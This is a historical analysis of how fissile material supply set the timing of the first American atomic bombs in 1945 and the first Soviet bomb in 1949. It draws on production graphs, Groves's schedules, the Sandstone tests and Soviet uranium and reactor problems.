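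The New Mexico test showed that this forecast was far too low. In *The Test*, his report to Stimson two days later, Groves put the yield above 15,000 to 20,000 tons and called it "beyond the most optimistic expectations of anyone". By the end of July his estimate was 21,000 to 24,000 tons, four or five times the April forecast. *Foreword* (2021), the introduction to a collection of papers on wartime Los Alamos, says many of the scientists were surprised too. Lawrence, who watched from 27 miles away, was instead amazed that everything had gone so exactly as his colleagues had calculated, so the theorists may have been less pessimistic than Groves.

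The Trinity test used a whole core, and Wellerstein estimates that Hanford separated only about one core's worth of plutonium in July. Los Alamos did not test the gun bomb before it was used, because it was confident that the gun would work and because a test would have used up almost all the highly enriched uranium it had received.

### The bomb that Groves held back

Once implosion had worked, Los Alamos could use it for uranium as well. Groves wrote in a memo to the Army's chief of staff, reproduced in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, that he expected three or four bombs in September. One of them would be a uranium implosion bomb with about two-thirds of the effect of the bomb tested in New Mexico. He planned another of these weaker bombs for October and expected the uranium type to match the plutonium one by November. Wellerstein estimates that with the gun design, Oak Ridge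 could have supplied enough uranium for a second bomb only in mid-September, and for others about two months apart.

Groves also offered to combine uranium and plutonium in one bomb, which could slightly increase the number of bombs available by mid-October. If the Army decided to do this before 1 August, there would probably be no delay. A later decision would initially set production back by ten days, and catching up would take about a month. At the production rate Groves expected for September, a ten-day delay meant about one fewer bomb.

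He had not made the change because new designs could always run into difficulties, and he thought it wiser to see what the existing bombs did first. This was sensible, because the possible gain was small and more than two months away, while any trouble would have come just as the Army was preparing to use its first bombs.

According to the memo, raising Hanford's output also increased the share of plutonium-240, which Groves feared could set off the chain reaction too early and make the explosion smaller. He still expected a blast equivalent to thousands of tons of TNT, but each kilogram of plutonium made at the higher rate might be less effective in a bomb.

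### What the Sandstone tests gained

Composite cores, which use both plutonium and enriched uranium, became available in 1946. They suited the postwar supply because Oak Ridge was making much more enriched uranium than Hanford was making plutonium. Replacing some of the plutonium in each core with uranium let the Army make more bombs from the same amount of plutonium. None of the first five nuclear explosions used a composite core, but by January 1948, 41 of the 50 cores in the American stockpile were composite.

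*Operation SANDSTONE*, Los Alamos's own account, describes the wartime bombs as conservative and says that the laboratory had set aside other designs that would have used fissile material more efficiently, in favour of simpler ones. By 1947 the United States had decided to base its defence on atomic weapons but was having trouble producing enough fissile material for them, so more efficient designs became urgent.

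In the spring of 1948 scientists tested three new bomb designs at Enewetak, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. The Defense Nuclear Agency dates the explosions to 15 April, 1 May and 15 May, local time, and gives their yields as 37,000, 49,000 and 18,000 tons of TNT. The largest was more than twice as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. Production of the old cores stopped before the third test.

The stockpile grew from about 50 bombs in mid-1948 to about 170 a year later. Higher plant output accounted for part of the increase, but better designs probably explain much of it. The first 50 bombs had taken three years to accumulate, or about 17 a year, and plant output is unlikely to have risen sevenfold in a year to supply the next 120. The comparison is rough, because some of the new bombs may have used uranium that was already in storage.

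The Sandstone tests took more than 10,000 people and cost around $20 million. Hanford had cost $390 million by the end of 1945, so getting a quarter more bombs from the same plutonium would have been worth roughly $100 million of plant, about five times the cost of the tests.

The tests were possible only because there was some fissile material to spare, though not much. Six cores went to the Pacific, but the Atomic Energy Commission allowed the scientists to use only three, about 6% of the stockpile. Los Alamos had begun calculations on one of the improvements in March 1945, when it did not have enough plutonium for even one bomb. More theoretical work could have improved the design on paper, but a full-scale test that summer would have used up a bomb the Army was waiting to drop.

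## What set the dates of July and August 1945

According to Atomic Archive's *Freezing Weapon Design*, Los Alamos froze the design of the uranium gun bomb in February 1945 and approved the implosion design for the plutonium bomb in March. By then the plants had delivered less than half the uranium needed for one bomb and almost no plutonium. A shortage of uranium held up the Hiroshima bomb until mid-July, but Los Alamos received enough plutonium for a bomb several weeks before the rest of that bomb was ready.

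### Reconstructing the output

The Army guarded its production figures closely because anyone who knew them could estimate how many bombs the United States had. Wellerstein recovered them from two graphs in the secret history that Groves commissioned. The government released the uranium graph on microfilm in 1977. It blacked out the plutonium graph in a 2014 release, but Wellerstein found a 1991 release of it in a Hanford database. The scan was so poor that he had to measure the curves in pixels and work out what they represented.

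The table combines his figures with a third set, the plutonium that Los Alamos received, which he read off a graph in a 2010 health study. All amounts are running totals in kilograms, and the Hanford figures are for the end of the month.

| 1945 | Enriched uranium shipped to Los Alamos | Plutonium separated at Hanford | Plutonium received at Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 26.4 (4 March) | 0.5 | – |
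| March | 31.9 (25 March) | 0.9 | – |
| April | 38.7 (22 April) | 1.6 | 0.7 (25 April) |
| May | 44.6 (20 May) | 8.5 | 6.4 (30 May) |
| June | – | 13.7 | 12.5 (27 June) |
| July | 64.3 (17 July) | 20.2 | 18.7 (1 August) |
| August | 80.8 (12 August) | 32.8 | 27.6 (29 August) |
| September | 104.4 (9 September) | 44.5 | – |
| December | 256.8 (30 December) | 102.0 | – |

The uranium figures are more reliable. The original graph counts only uranium-235, so Wellerstein divided by the enrichment to get the total weight of the uranium. He assumed that each enrichment figure describes everything shipped so far, but it may describe only the latest batch. In that case, the total on 17 July was about 67 kg, and Oak Ridge had shipped the 64 kg for the Hiroshima bomb about a week earlier than the table implies.

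The plutonium figures are rougher. One pixel on the graph represents about 1.2 kg, so the output for a single month could easily be wrong by a kilogram or more. Wellerstein checked the curve against shipping records for the first four months of 1947, which add up to 36 kg. His curve gives 33 kg, and most of the difference falls in one month. The Department of Energy says that production rose fivefold from April to May and was higher still in June. Wellerstein's curve shows a more than eightfold rise in May and slightly lower output in June, but the graph is too coarse to show which account is correct.

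The Hanford total runs four days to about two weeks ahead of the Los Alamos total, mostly because of the time it took to pack and move the plutonium. Hanford shipped whatever was ready once a week, and the drive took 36 hours. Colonel Matthias recalls in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Colonel Franklin Matthias's Interview* (1965) that he chose Army ambulances because they attracted no attention. Groves's biographer explains in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Robert S. Norris Interview* (2013) that the convoy from Hanford handed its load to another convoy in Utah, so that neither crew knew both ends of the journey. Closer to July and August, some of the plutonium went by air, which would have saved a day or two per shipment, and more if flights replaced the weekly schedule.

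### Why Hanford delivered so little at first

With three reactors at full power, Hanford should have produced about 17 kg of plutonium a month. It separated 6.9 kg in May, 5.2 kg in June and 6.6 kg in July, about 30 to 40% of that rate. All three reactors had been at full power since 8 March, but much of the plutonium they made was still inside them or in the cooling pools. Monthly output first passed 17 kg in October.

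The Hanford graph has a second curve that may show this stock building up. The curve makes better sense as grams of plutonium in the slugs removed from the reactors than as tonnes of irradiated uranium processed, which is how Wellerstein reads it. His reading would mean that Hanford had extracted 269 kg of plutonium from 331 tonnes of uranium by the end of 1946, or more than 800 grams per tonne, but the early slugs contained only about 250 grams per tonne. If the curve does show plutonium in the removed slugs, those removed each month from April to June contained 7 to 9 kg, and those removed in July contained 19 kg. The total plutonium separated reached the levels on this curve about two months later.

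If so, output was low from May to July because the slugs that operators removed each month in the spring held less than half as much plutonium as the reactors were making.

### A year of forecasts

The table lists several forecasts by Groves of when the bombs would be ready, and one that his assistant, Colonel L. E. Seeman, gave by telephone on 13 August.

| Date of forecast | Uranium gun bomb | Plutonium implosion bomb | Later bombs |
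|---|---|---|---|
| August 1944 | 1 August 1945 | first half of 1945 | – |
| End of December 1944 | around the end of July | late July or early August | – |
| 23 April 1945 | about 1 August | test in early July, combat bombs from late August | second gun bomb by the end of the year, implosion bombs every ten days |
| 30 July 1945 | last parts already overseas | last parts leaving San Francisco that day | 3 or 4 in September, 3 or 4 in October, at least 5 in November, 7 in December |
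| 13 August 1945 | dropped on 6 August | dropped on 9 August | one about 23 August, up to seven by the end of October |

The forecast for the uranium bomb barely changed in a year and turned out to be almost exactly right. In August 1944, however, little evidence supported it. Y-12 was breaking down, K-25 had no barrier, and the Department of Energy says that only the most optimistic people on the project would have agreed with Groves. Even in November 1944 Oak Ridge was shipping only 77 grams of enriched uranium a day. At that rate the last of the 64 kg would have left at the end of 1946, so Groves was counting on improvements that had not yet been made at the plants.

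The forecasts for the plutonium bomb changed much more. Groves had hoped for one in the first half of 1945 but gave that up because of trouble with implosion. His April estimate was two or three weeks too pessimistic. He had set aside time for a second test by 1 August, in case the first went badly, and expected combat bombs only after that. Most of the difference is probably because the first test went so well that Los Alamos did not need another and could use the next core in a combat bomb.

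### The uranium bomb

The gun bomb was ready by early May except for its uranium. Oak Ridge had by then shipped about two-thirds of the uranium the bomb needed, and output was falling. At the rate of late April and May, the bomb would not have been ready until early September. A 60% rise in output over the next eight weeks, due partly to richer feed from K-25, allowed the project to meet Groves's date.

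After the last shipment, Los Alamos had about eleven days to finish the metal and get it to Tinian, the island in the western Pacific from which the bombers flew. It could do this only because everything else was in place. If Wellerstein's enrichment figures are for single batches, it had nearly three weeks, which was still little time. By 30 July Groves could report that the final parts were on Tinian. A caption quoted by Wellerstein dates the arrival of the last uranium pieces to 28 and 29 August, which must be a slip for July.

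The order to the bomber group allowed an attack on the first day, from about 3 August, when the crew could see the target. Clouds over Japan delayed the attack until 6 August.

The uranium supply therefore limited how soon this bomb could be used. Each week gained at Oak Ridge before July would have moved the date forward by about a week, depending on the weather.

Groves also rejected a plan that would have produced more bombs from the same uranium. In a reader discussion under *The Third Shot and Beyond (1945)*, Wellerstein (2012) mentions that after the New Mexico test Oppenheimer suggested using the uranium from the gun bomb to make eight implosion bombs instead. Each bomb would have needed less uranium, but Groves refused because the change would have delayed their use.

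### Six weeks with enough plutonium

Los Alamos had received 6.4 kg of plutonium by 30 May, slightly more than it needed for one core. The test took place 47 days later, on 16 July. By 27 June the total had reached 12.5 kg, enough for two cores, but the second did not explode over Nagasaki until 9 August, 43 days later.

Part of this time went into turning the deliveries into a core. Hanford sent the plutonium as a salt, and Los Alamos had to purify it, convert it to metal and shape it. Plutonium changes form with temperature and is extremely toxic, so Los Alamos could not simply use the methods for other metals. According to Atomic Archive, the chemists and metallurgists had precise techniques only just before the large deliveries began in May. If the techniques had come a month later, metalworking would have delayed the test.

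The receipts overstate how much plutonium was available. Some stayed behind in solutions and scrap, and until late June physicists borrowed metal to measure how close the core would come to a chain reaction. If a tenth of the plutonium was lost or in use elsewhere, Los Alamos had enough for the first core in early June and for the second on 4 July, about a week later than the totals suggest. The first core's date is still about six weeks before the test.

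The explosives took longer. To compress the core evenly, Los Alamos surrounded it with explosive lenses, blocks that shape the blast as a glass lens shapes light. In March it had set the test for 4 July and assigned three senior scientists, who called themselves the Cow Puncher Committee, to keep implosion on schedule. The moulds for the full-sized lenses arrived late, which delayed their testing and production. In mid-June the committee decided that 13 July was the earliest possible date for the test and 23 July a more likely one. At the end of June it chose 16 July, to allow time for some important measurements.

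Los Alamos's official history attributes the slip to the lenses and the tight supply of plutonium. The supply seems to have been the smaller problem, since the laboratory had enough plutonium for two cores by the time it chose the final date. But the planners could not have known that in March and April, when they had received less than a kilogram and had to plan around the deliveries Hanford had promised.

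Good explosive lenses remained scarce until the end. In early July George Kistiakowsky, the chemist in charge of the explosives, spent a night repairing flawed castings because there were too few sound ones. Three days before the planned test, Los Alamos fired a full-scale trial of the explosives without plutonium, and Morgan reports that the first analysis suggested the bomb would not work. Hans Bethe found a mistake in that analysis the day before the test. If the trial had really failed, the laboratory would have had to correct the design before it could use the plutonium.

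On the morning of the test, rain delayed the explosion by about an hour and a half. Truman was already at Potsdam, near Berlin, for a conference with Churchill and Stalin that opened the next day. He wanted the result before he negotiated, which was one reason nobody wanted to postpone the test again.

### The vessel that Los Alamos did not use

The plans for the test show how the value of a core changed as Hanford's deliveries came closer. In early 1944 plutonium was so scarce that Los Alamos wanted to be able to recover it if the bomb fizzled. Morgan describes proposals to set off the bomb in an underground bunker, a heap of sand, a large mass of water or a steel vessel. In a tenth-scale experiment with water, the team recovered 86% of the metal used in place of plutonium.

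The laboratory chose the vessel and named it Jumbo. Three manufacturers thought they could cast it in steel, but two of the firms involved then expressed doubts, and Oppenheimer cancelled the cast version in June 1944. The boiler-maker Babcock & Wilcox instead welded the vessel from thick plates. It weighed 214 tons, and three tractors hauled it 30 miles across the desert on a 64-tyre trailer.

By March 1945 Los Alamos had decided not to test the bomb inside Jumbo, the steel vessel built to contain the plutonium if the test fizzled. The steel would have blocked the cameras and other instruments recording how the explosion developed. The laboratory was risking a whole core, equal to about four weeks of Hanford's output in July, to get better measurements. Losing a core in a fizzle would have been serious, but a failed test that left no clear record could have caused a longer delay. Jumbo stood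 800 yards from the explosion and survived it.

### From the test to Nagasaki

After 16 July the scientists knew that the implosion bomb worked, and there was enough plutonium for a second one, but it took another 24 days to use it. Los Alamos had to finish the core, the explosives and casings had to cross the Pacific, and crews on Tinian then had to assemble the bomb. According to Groves's memo *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, the last parts were due to leave San Francisco by air that day. The attack was planned for 11 August but moved forward by two days because forecasters expected bad weather from the 10th.

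The third plutonium bomb suggests how long the work took once the design was proven. Los Alamos had received enough plutonium for three cores by 1 August, and the Army expected to have the next bomb ready about 23 August. That is 22 days, about half as long as the second core took. If Los Alamos could have worked as fast on the second, a bomb would have been ready around 19 July, three weeks before Nagasaki and almost two weeks before the uranium bomb.

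That would have required the lenses to arrive early enough for a test in the second half of June. The estimate is generous because it assumes a new laboratory process would have gone as smoothly in June as in August, and it leaves out losses of plutonium. If a tenth of the material was lost or in use elsewhere, the gain falls to about two and a half weeks. Still, implosion was what held up the plutonium bomb over those weeks, so more plutonium in May would not have changed the date of the test.

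The margin was small, though. If the lenses had been ready two months sooner, Los Alamos would have had to wait for plutonium, because by 9 May it had received only 1.6 kg. Germany had surrendered the day before, so even a perfect implosion design could not have given the Army a plutonium bomb in time for the war in Europe.

### The third bomb

On 13 August General John Hull, who was helping to plan the invasion of Japan, telephoned Seeman to ask what bombs he could expect. In the transcript Wellerstein published, Seeman promised one about 23 August and another in early September, with a third by the end of that month and perhaps a fourth. Three more were likely in October. Hull wondered whether to drop each bomb as it arrived or save them to use against troops behind the landing beaches. He thought that if another bomb had been ready, "today would be a good day to drop it".

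Seeman's total of seven by the end of October agrees well with Hanford's actual output. A bomb for late October would have needed plutonium separated by about the end of September, to leave a month for shipping, metalworking and assembly. Hanford had separated 44.5 kg by then, enough for seven cores. The test and the Nagasaki bomb had used two of these, leaving five. The two uranium implosion bombs that Groves planned for September and October would have brought the total to seven.

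After the first implosion bomb worked, the number and timing of bombs again depended on the supply of fissile material. Higher output and better use of the uranium could together raise the rate above three a month. In late July Groves told Stimson that exceeding that rate required design changes.

Uranium alone would have supplied bombs more slowly, but not as slowly as Wellerstein thought in 2012. Using an old figure for Y-12, he guessed that Oak Ridge could have supplied enough uranium for about one gun-type bomb a year. According to his later table, it had shipped enough for a second by the end of September 1945 and for a third by late November.

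### How much Groves's speed-up gained

All these dates depended on when Hanford delivered its plutonium. One account credits Groves with that timing. According to this account, if DuPont had kept to its own schedule, there would not have been enough plutonium for a test until mid-October, or for a combat bomb until mid-November at the earliest. Groves made the company go faster, and both bombs were ready at almost the same time.

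The claim fits the biographer Robert Norris's general view. In a talk summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *Racing to the Finish* (2001), he argued that historians had exaggerated the scientists' role and neglected engineering and administration, and that Groves was the project's indispensable person. Norris also says that by early 1945 Groves could foresee roughly when he would have enough plutonium. Groves therefore had a schedule he could try to shorten.

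The operators could deliver plutonium sooner by running the reactors at higher power, removing slugs earlier or cooling them for less time. If the power of the B and D reactors rose steadily, they had made enough plutonium for two cores by late January, five months before Los Alamos received that much.

A chart from January 1944 supports the October date. Nichols (1944) sent it to Groves to help him decide how fast to build the reactors. The chart drew on notes by Roger Williams, who ran DuPont's plutonium work, and lists deliveries in units of 12 or 18 kg, beginning in the thirteenth month after the first reactor was finished. B Reactor was finished in September 1944, so the first 12 kg would have been due around October 1945. Los Alamos had 12 kg in late June, more than three months earlier.

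But the chart was a cautious estimate, marked as not officially released by DuPont, and nobody had yet run a production reactor. It also underestimated Hanford's peacetime output. It projected a total of 108 to 126 kg by the twenty-first month, June 1946. Hanford had separated 199 kg by then, even though B Reactor had shut down in March and the war had been over for ten months. Much of the gap between the chart and what happened in the summer of 1945 must therefore be due to the plant working better than DuPont had been willing to promise.

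Hanford's records show that the operators did hurry. The Manhattan District notes that the cooling period rose from 35 to 60 days during 1945, so the shorter wait had saved 25 days on each batch. The second curve on Wellerstein's graph suggests a larger effect, if it does show plutonium leaving the reactors. On that reading, Hanford took about two months to separate the plutonium after the slugs came out in the summer of 1945, and about four months by the spring of 1946.

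If Hanford had worked at its 1946 pace from the start, Los Alamos would have had enough plutonium for one core at the end of July and for two at the end of August. If each bomb had then taken three weeks, as the third did, the test would have been around 21 August and a combat bomb would have been ready around 18 September. The delay would have been five or six weeks, less than half of the three months that the claim implies. Removing slugs early may have saved more time, but the figures do not show how much.

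The speed-up was therefore real and probably saved more than a month, though the October date makes it look larger than it was. It was as much the work of DuPont's operators and Matthias as of Groves. It did not affect the Hiroshima bomb, which used no plutonium. Without the speed-up, the Army would have had only the uranium bomb in August 1945, and would have had to use it before anyone had tested an implosion bomb.

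## The Soviet bomb: a known design and four years of plant building

By October 1945 spies had given the Soviet Union a very detailed description of the American implosion bomb. Soviet chemists did not produce their first plutonium metal until April 1949, and the first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August that year. The three and a half years between the description and the metal are a partial test of how much a known design helps without fissile material.

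### What the spies sent

Soviet physicists had made a good start on their own. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated a critical mass of 10 kg, close to the 9 kg that the British MAUD committee thought most likely. The German invasion that June stopped nearly all such work, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018).

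John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report that autumn. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap, so the Soviet government did not act on the summary. Stalin approved a small research project on 28 September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it. The table draws on Ord's list of what the spies supplied and on Holloway's account.

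| Date | Information |
|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Summary of the MAUD report |
| March 1943 | Reactors can run on natural uranium and make plutonium, which could be used in a bomb |
| Winter of 1944–45 | Plutonium's spontaneous fission |
| March 1945 | Implosion as a possible technique |
| September 1945 | Details of the explosive lenses |
| October 1945 | Very detailed description of the implosion bomb |

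Soviet physicists had at first considered only even mixtures of uranium with graphite or heavy water, which would not work without enriched uranium. When they learned in March 1943 that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, they almost immediately thought of placing it in separate lumps. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos from August 1944, later told the Soviets about plutonium's spontaneous fission, which had led the Americans to abandon their gun-type plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists could not have measured it themselves, because they had no plutonium. By the beginning of 1945, according to Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, Soviet intelligence had a clear general picture of the Manhattan Project.

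The American government published the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945. It covered enrichment, reactors and plutonium but left out implosion. Soviet scientists already knew most of this, so the report was useful mainly for checking what spies had told them. The second version accidentally gave them a clue by leaving out a sentence from the first about reactor poisoning, the effect that had stopped Hanford's first reactor. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and saw that the subject must be important.

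Kurchatov could show the intelligence to hardly anyone. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he instead suggested ideas at seminars, which his colleagues then researched themselves. Beria trusted neither the spies nor the scientists. Wellerstein says in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Alex Wellerstein’s Interview* (2013) that Beria gave the same problem to two teams that did not know about each other, and that the programme ended up repeating all the American experiments.

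### A crash programme after Hiroshima

The project stayed small throughout the war. Holloway estimates that it had about 1,000 people in early 1945, perhaps fewer. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more. Stalin and his ministers knew a good deal about the American bomb by then but saw no need to hurry.

Hiroshima changed the Soviet leaders' minds about the bomb, and on 20 August 1945 Stalin signed a decree that set up a special committee for it and an organisation to build and run the plants. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale" and spare no expense. Kurchatov at first promised bombs for 1947, but Beria later had to write to Stalin that the programme could not meet that date.

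By 1951, the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people, according to official figures, nearly five times the Manhattan Project's peak. About half of them worked on obtaining uranium, with about 200,000 mining it in Eastern Europe and more than 100,000 mining or looking for it in the Soviet Union. Another 200,000 or more worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and plants. These figures date from two years after the first test, so they don't show how many people it took to make the first bomb.

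### The search for uranium

In 1943 the Soviet Union had only a couple of tonnes of uranium. It officially asked the United States, then its ally, for a kilogram of the pure metal, and the Americans agreed but deliberately sent impure uranium. In August 1945 Soviet officials still did not know where the uranium for their reactors would come from. They knew of undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and an old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, which they did not expect to yield much.

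The first large supply of uranium came from Germany. In May 1945 a Soviet team that included Khariton went there to look for nuclear scientists and materials. He and the physicist Isaak Kikoin found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a town called Neustadt. American troops had already removed about 1,000 tons from an area due to become part of the Soviet zone.

Kurchatov told Khariton that the Neustadt oxide saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Ord says it saved a year on the first plutonium reactor, which is probably an overstatement. The oxide contained about 85 tons of uranium, enough for an experimental reactor like Fermi's in Chicago, which held about 50. Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, puts the load of the first production reactor at 120–130 tonnes, so that reactor also needed uranium from elsewhere.

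Most of the uranium came from Eastern Europe. In 1946 the Soviet Union discovered large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in its zone of Germany. The ore was poor. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, says that the Soviet Union often had to use ore with as little as 1–2% uranium, and Wellerstein puts its domestic ores below 1%. Ignoring losses, filling the first production reactor once would have taken about 12,500 tonnes of 1% ore, or about 230 tonnes of the best ore from the Congo. In the early 1950s the reactor used about 340 tonnes of uranium a year, which would have required 34,000 tonnes of 1% ore.

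Wellerstein argues that the Soviet Union could use such poor ore because it had forced labour, and that American companies would not have thought it worth mining. Forced labour was important, but the claim about American companies is too strong, since the wartime Army paid to extract uranium from Colorado mining waste that contained only 0.25% uranium oxide. That waste was already above ground, though, while the Soviet Union had to open new mines.

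The programme also needed help to turn ore into pure metal. Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for the German project, went to the Soviet Union in 1945 and became a key figure at a plant in Elektrostal, near Moscow. The process used very pure calcium. A chemical works at Bitterfeld in East Germany supplied 30 tons of it a month, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year.

### The leaking reactor

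The experimental reactor started in December 1946. Beria came to watch and asked how he could be sure it was really running.

The first production reactor, called A, started on 10 June 1948 in the Urals and reached its full 100 megawatts twelve days later. Like Hanford's reactors, it used natural uranium, graphite and cooling water. Diakov describes how the aluminium tubes and slug jackets corroded, the uranium swelled, and water leaked into the graphite. After each leak, the operators shut the reactor down for up to ten hours to dry the graphite with air. By January 1949 the leaks were so frequent that the operators stopped the reactor and replaced all the tubes, restarting it on 26 March. Holloway remembers the shutdown as a year long, but by Diakov's dates it lasted about three months.

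Knowing about DuPont's trouble with slugs did not teach Soviet factories how to make tubes and slugs that would last. The clue about reactor poisoning may have been more useful, since Diakov does not list poisoning among the reactor's early problems.

Reactor A made about 100 grams of plutonium a day at 100 megawatts, so it would have made about 19 kg between reaching full power and the end of 1948 if it had run without stopping. Diakov estimates that it actually made 16.5 kg that year, enough for two cores.

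That plutonium was still inside the slugs. The first slugs stayed in the reactor for about 100 days and then cooled for 30 to 40, so chemical separation could not have started before November 1948. The first plutonium metal was made on 16 April 1949, at least five months after the slugs were ready to process if the operators kept to those times. At Hanford the first batch had spent 38 days in the separation buildings, although Los Alamos then had to turn it into metal. The three-month shutdown may have delayed the first bomb less than its length suggests, because the chemists still had to process slugs removed earlier.

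Haste made the work more dangerous. Brown, a historian of the plutonium plant, writes that it had accidents from its first day and that its managers saved money on training, safety and radiation monitoring. Workers had to memorise complicated procedures without learning how dangerous the materials were. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Holloway's (2004) review of Kruglov's book, also describes damage to workers' health and the environment.

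Enrichment took even longer. All four large Soviet enrichment plants initially used gaseous diffusion, and Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, dates the earliest to 1949. Like the reactor, the first diffusion plant had serious trouble starting up, and the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. K-25 had also taken about two years to go from its first uranium to bomb-grade product. Holloway says the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type weapon if the enriched uranium had come sooner. The supply of fissile material therefore determined both when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb and which kind it tested.

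### Where the extra fourteen months went

The following intervals start in September 1942 for the full American commitment, when Groves took over, and with the decree of August 1945 for the Soviet one.

| Stage | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Full commitment to first reactor | 2½ months | 16 months |
| First reactor to first production reactor | 21½ months | 17½ months |
| First production reactor to test | 10 months | 14½ months |
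| Total | 34 months | 48 months |

The Soviet programme took 14 months longer than the American one even though it had the design, and nearly all of the delay came before its first reactor started. In September 1942 the United States already had Sengier's ore in New York, a refinery making pure oxide and a factory making suitable graphite. At the equivalent point in its own programme, the Soviet Union still had to find most of its uranium.

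The result depends a good deal on the starting date. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, counts three and a half years for the United States, which cuts the difference to six months. He adds that no country has since built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project.

The Soviet Union went from an experimental reactor to a production reactor four months faster than the United States. It knew that a water-cooled graphite reactor would work, and its production reactor, A, had less than half the power of each Hanford reactor. The lower power then slowed plutonium production. A needed about 62 days at full power to make enough plutonium for a core, while Hanford's three reactors together had 7.5 times its power.

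Several other differences affect the comparison. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and ruined much of the country's industry, which was already smaller than America's. Beria's distrust led to duplicated work. But Soviet leaders knew that a bomb was possible, and about 200 German specialists worked for them. Kurchatov and Khariton, under pressure to be quick, also decided to copy the American plutonium bomb. Two programmes are too few to measure each of these effects separately.

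### How much time the spies saved

Estimates often put the time espionage saved at one to two years. The higher figure assumes that the Soviet Union gained by learning about plutonium in March 1943 instead of from the Smyth Report in August 1945. But the Soviet project was tiny in those years and had very little uranium, so it could not have done much with the head start. Wellerstein doubts that the spies saved much time, since Beria had so much of their information checked.

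The description of the implosion bomb may not have made the Soviet test happen any sooner either. Los Alamos took 27 months from its opening conference in April 1943 to the New Mexico test. The Soviet weapons laboratory opened in the spring of 1946. At the same pace, it would have had a working design by the summer of 1948 even without the description, at least seven months before it had any plutonium metal. The Soviet laboratory might well have worked more slowly than Los Alamos, which had more of the leading experts. The description also reduced the risk that the first test would fail.

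Fuchs's warning about spontaneous fission was probably worth more. Without it, Soviet designers might have planned a plutonium gun until they could test their own plutonium. The Americans needed 15 months from their first sample of reactor-made plutonium to their first test. If the Soviet Union had discovered the problem in November 1948, when it could first have processed fuel from A, the same 15 months would have delayed its test by six months, to February 1950. It could have found out sooner by extracting a trace of plutonium from its experimental reactor, so six months is an upper limit on the time the warning saved.

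The plutonium was therefore the last main part to arrive. The test came only four and a half months after the first plutonium metal was made, and part of that time must have gone into making the rest of the core and assembling the bomb.

### American forecasts

American officials and scientists mostly expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. The table shows some of their forecasts, a British intelligence forecast, and Kurchatov's promise.

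| Forecaster | When | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | October 1945 | 1950–1965 |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Kurchatov | after Hiroshima | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–1953 |
| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |
| British intelligence | July 1948 | January 1951 |
| Arthur Compton | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |

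Groves sometimes leaned towards an estimate of 15 to 20 years for a Soviet bomb, and War on the Rocks reports that Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build one. Groves accepted that Soviet scientists could work out the physics in a few years, but he doubted that Soviet industry could build the plants. He also knew that the Combined Development Trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, a fact kept secret from most other forecasters. Gordin points out that the lack of uranium and the state of Soviet industry did slow the programme most. But Groves underestimated how much Stalin could force the country to give up for the bomb.

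Many people also kept predicting that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in about five years, whatever year it was. They often meant different things by having a bomb, such as a first test, a working production system or a large stockpile.

The CIA relied heavily on prewar geological surveys. In June 1947 its analysts believed that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide available and another 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve. They knew that calcium from Bitterfeld was enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but thought the Soviet Union had too little ore for a programme of that size. By their own figures, the available oxide would have filled the first production reactor about three times. The estimate was a reason to expect a small arsenal, but it did not rule out an early first bomb.

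The same analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had, at best, a small reactor like Fermi's and would proceed from there at the American pace. That made January 1950 the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. American experience worked very well as a timetable in this case, although Steury criticises its use. The Soviet reactor had started six months before the analysts' report, and adding the American interval of 31½ months to its starting date gives August 1949, the month of the first Soviet test. This was partly luck, since the Soviet programme was faster than the American one up to the production reactor and slower afterwards.

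The CIA nevertheless moved towards a later date for the first Soviet bomb. In its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the agency told Truman that slow progress had alarmed the Soviet leadership in the summer of 1947, which fits Kurchatov's missed deadline. It also raised its estimate of Soviet uranium reserves and so predicted more bombs by 1955, but it kept mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first. According to Burr, analysts repeated that date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test and three days before Truman announced it.

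## How output grew after the war

The American plants kept running after Japan surrendered, so their records show how much the plants could produce once construction was complete and the operators had some experience. Oak Ridge shipped nearly four times as much highly enriched uranium a day in 1946 as in early August 1945. Hanford's plutonium output peaked in November 1945 and had fallen by more than half by early 1947.

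### Uranium without the calutrons

In the weeks before 12 August 1945, Oak Ridge shipped an average of 0.63 kg of highly enriched uranium a day. The rate was 1.85 kg a day in December and averaged 2.3 kg a day in 1946. Oak Ridge shipped 839 kg that year, more than three times its total from all earlier years. Wellerstein describes output as mostly constant from the spring of 1946, at about 70 kg a month. But he has totals only for the beginning and end of the year and interpolates between them, so output may well have kept rising.

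Much of the growth came from facilities that were still unfinished when the war ended. The builders handed over the last part of K-25 on 11 September 1945 and completed its extension, K-27, by December. Y-12 also gained its last two Beta racetracks.

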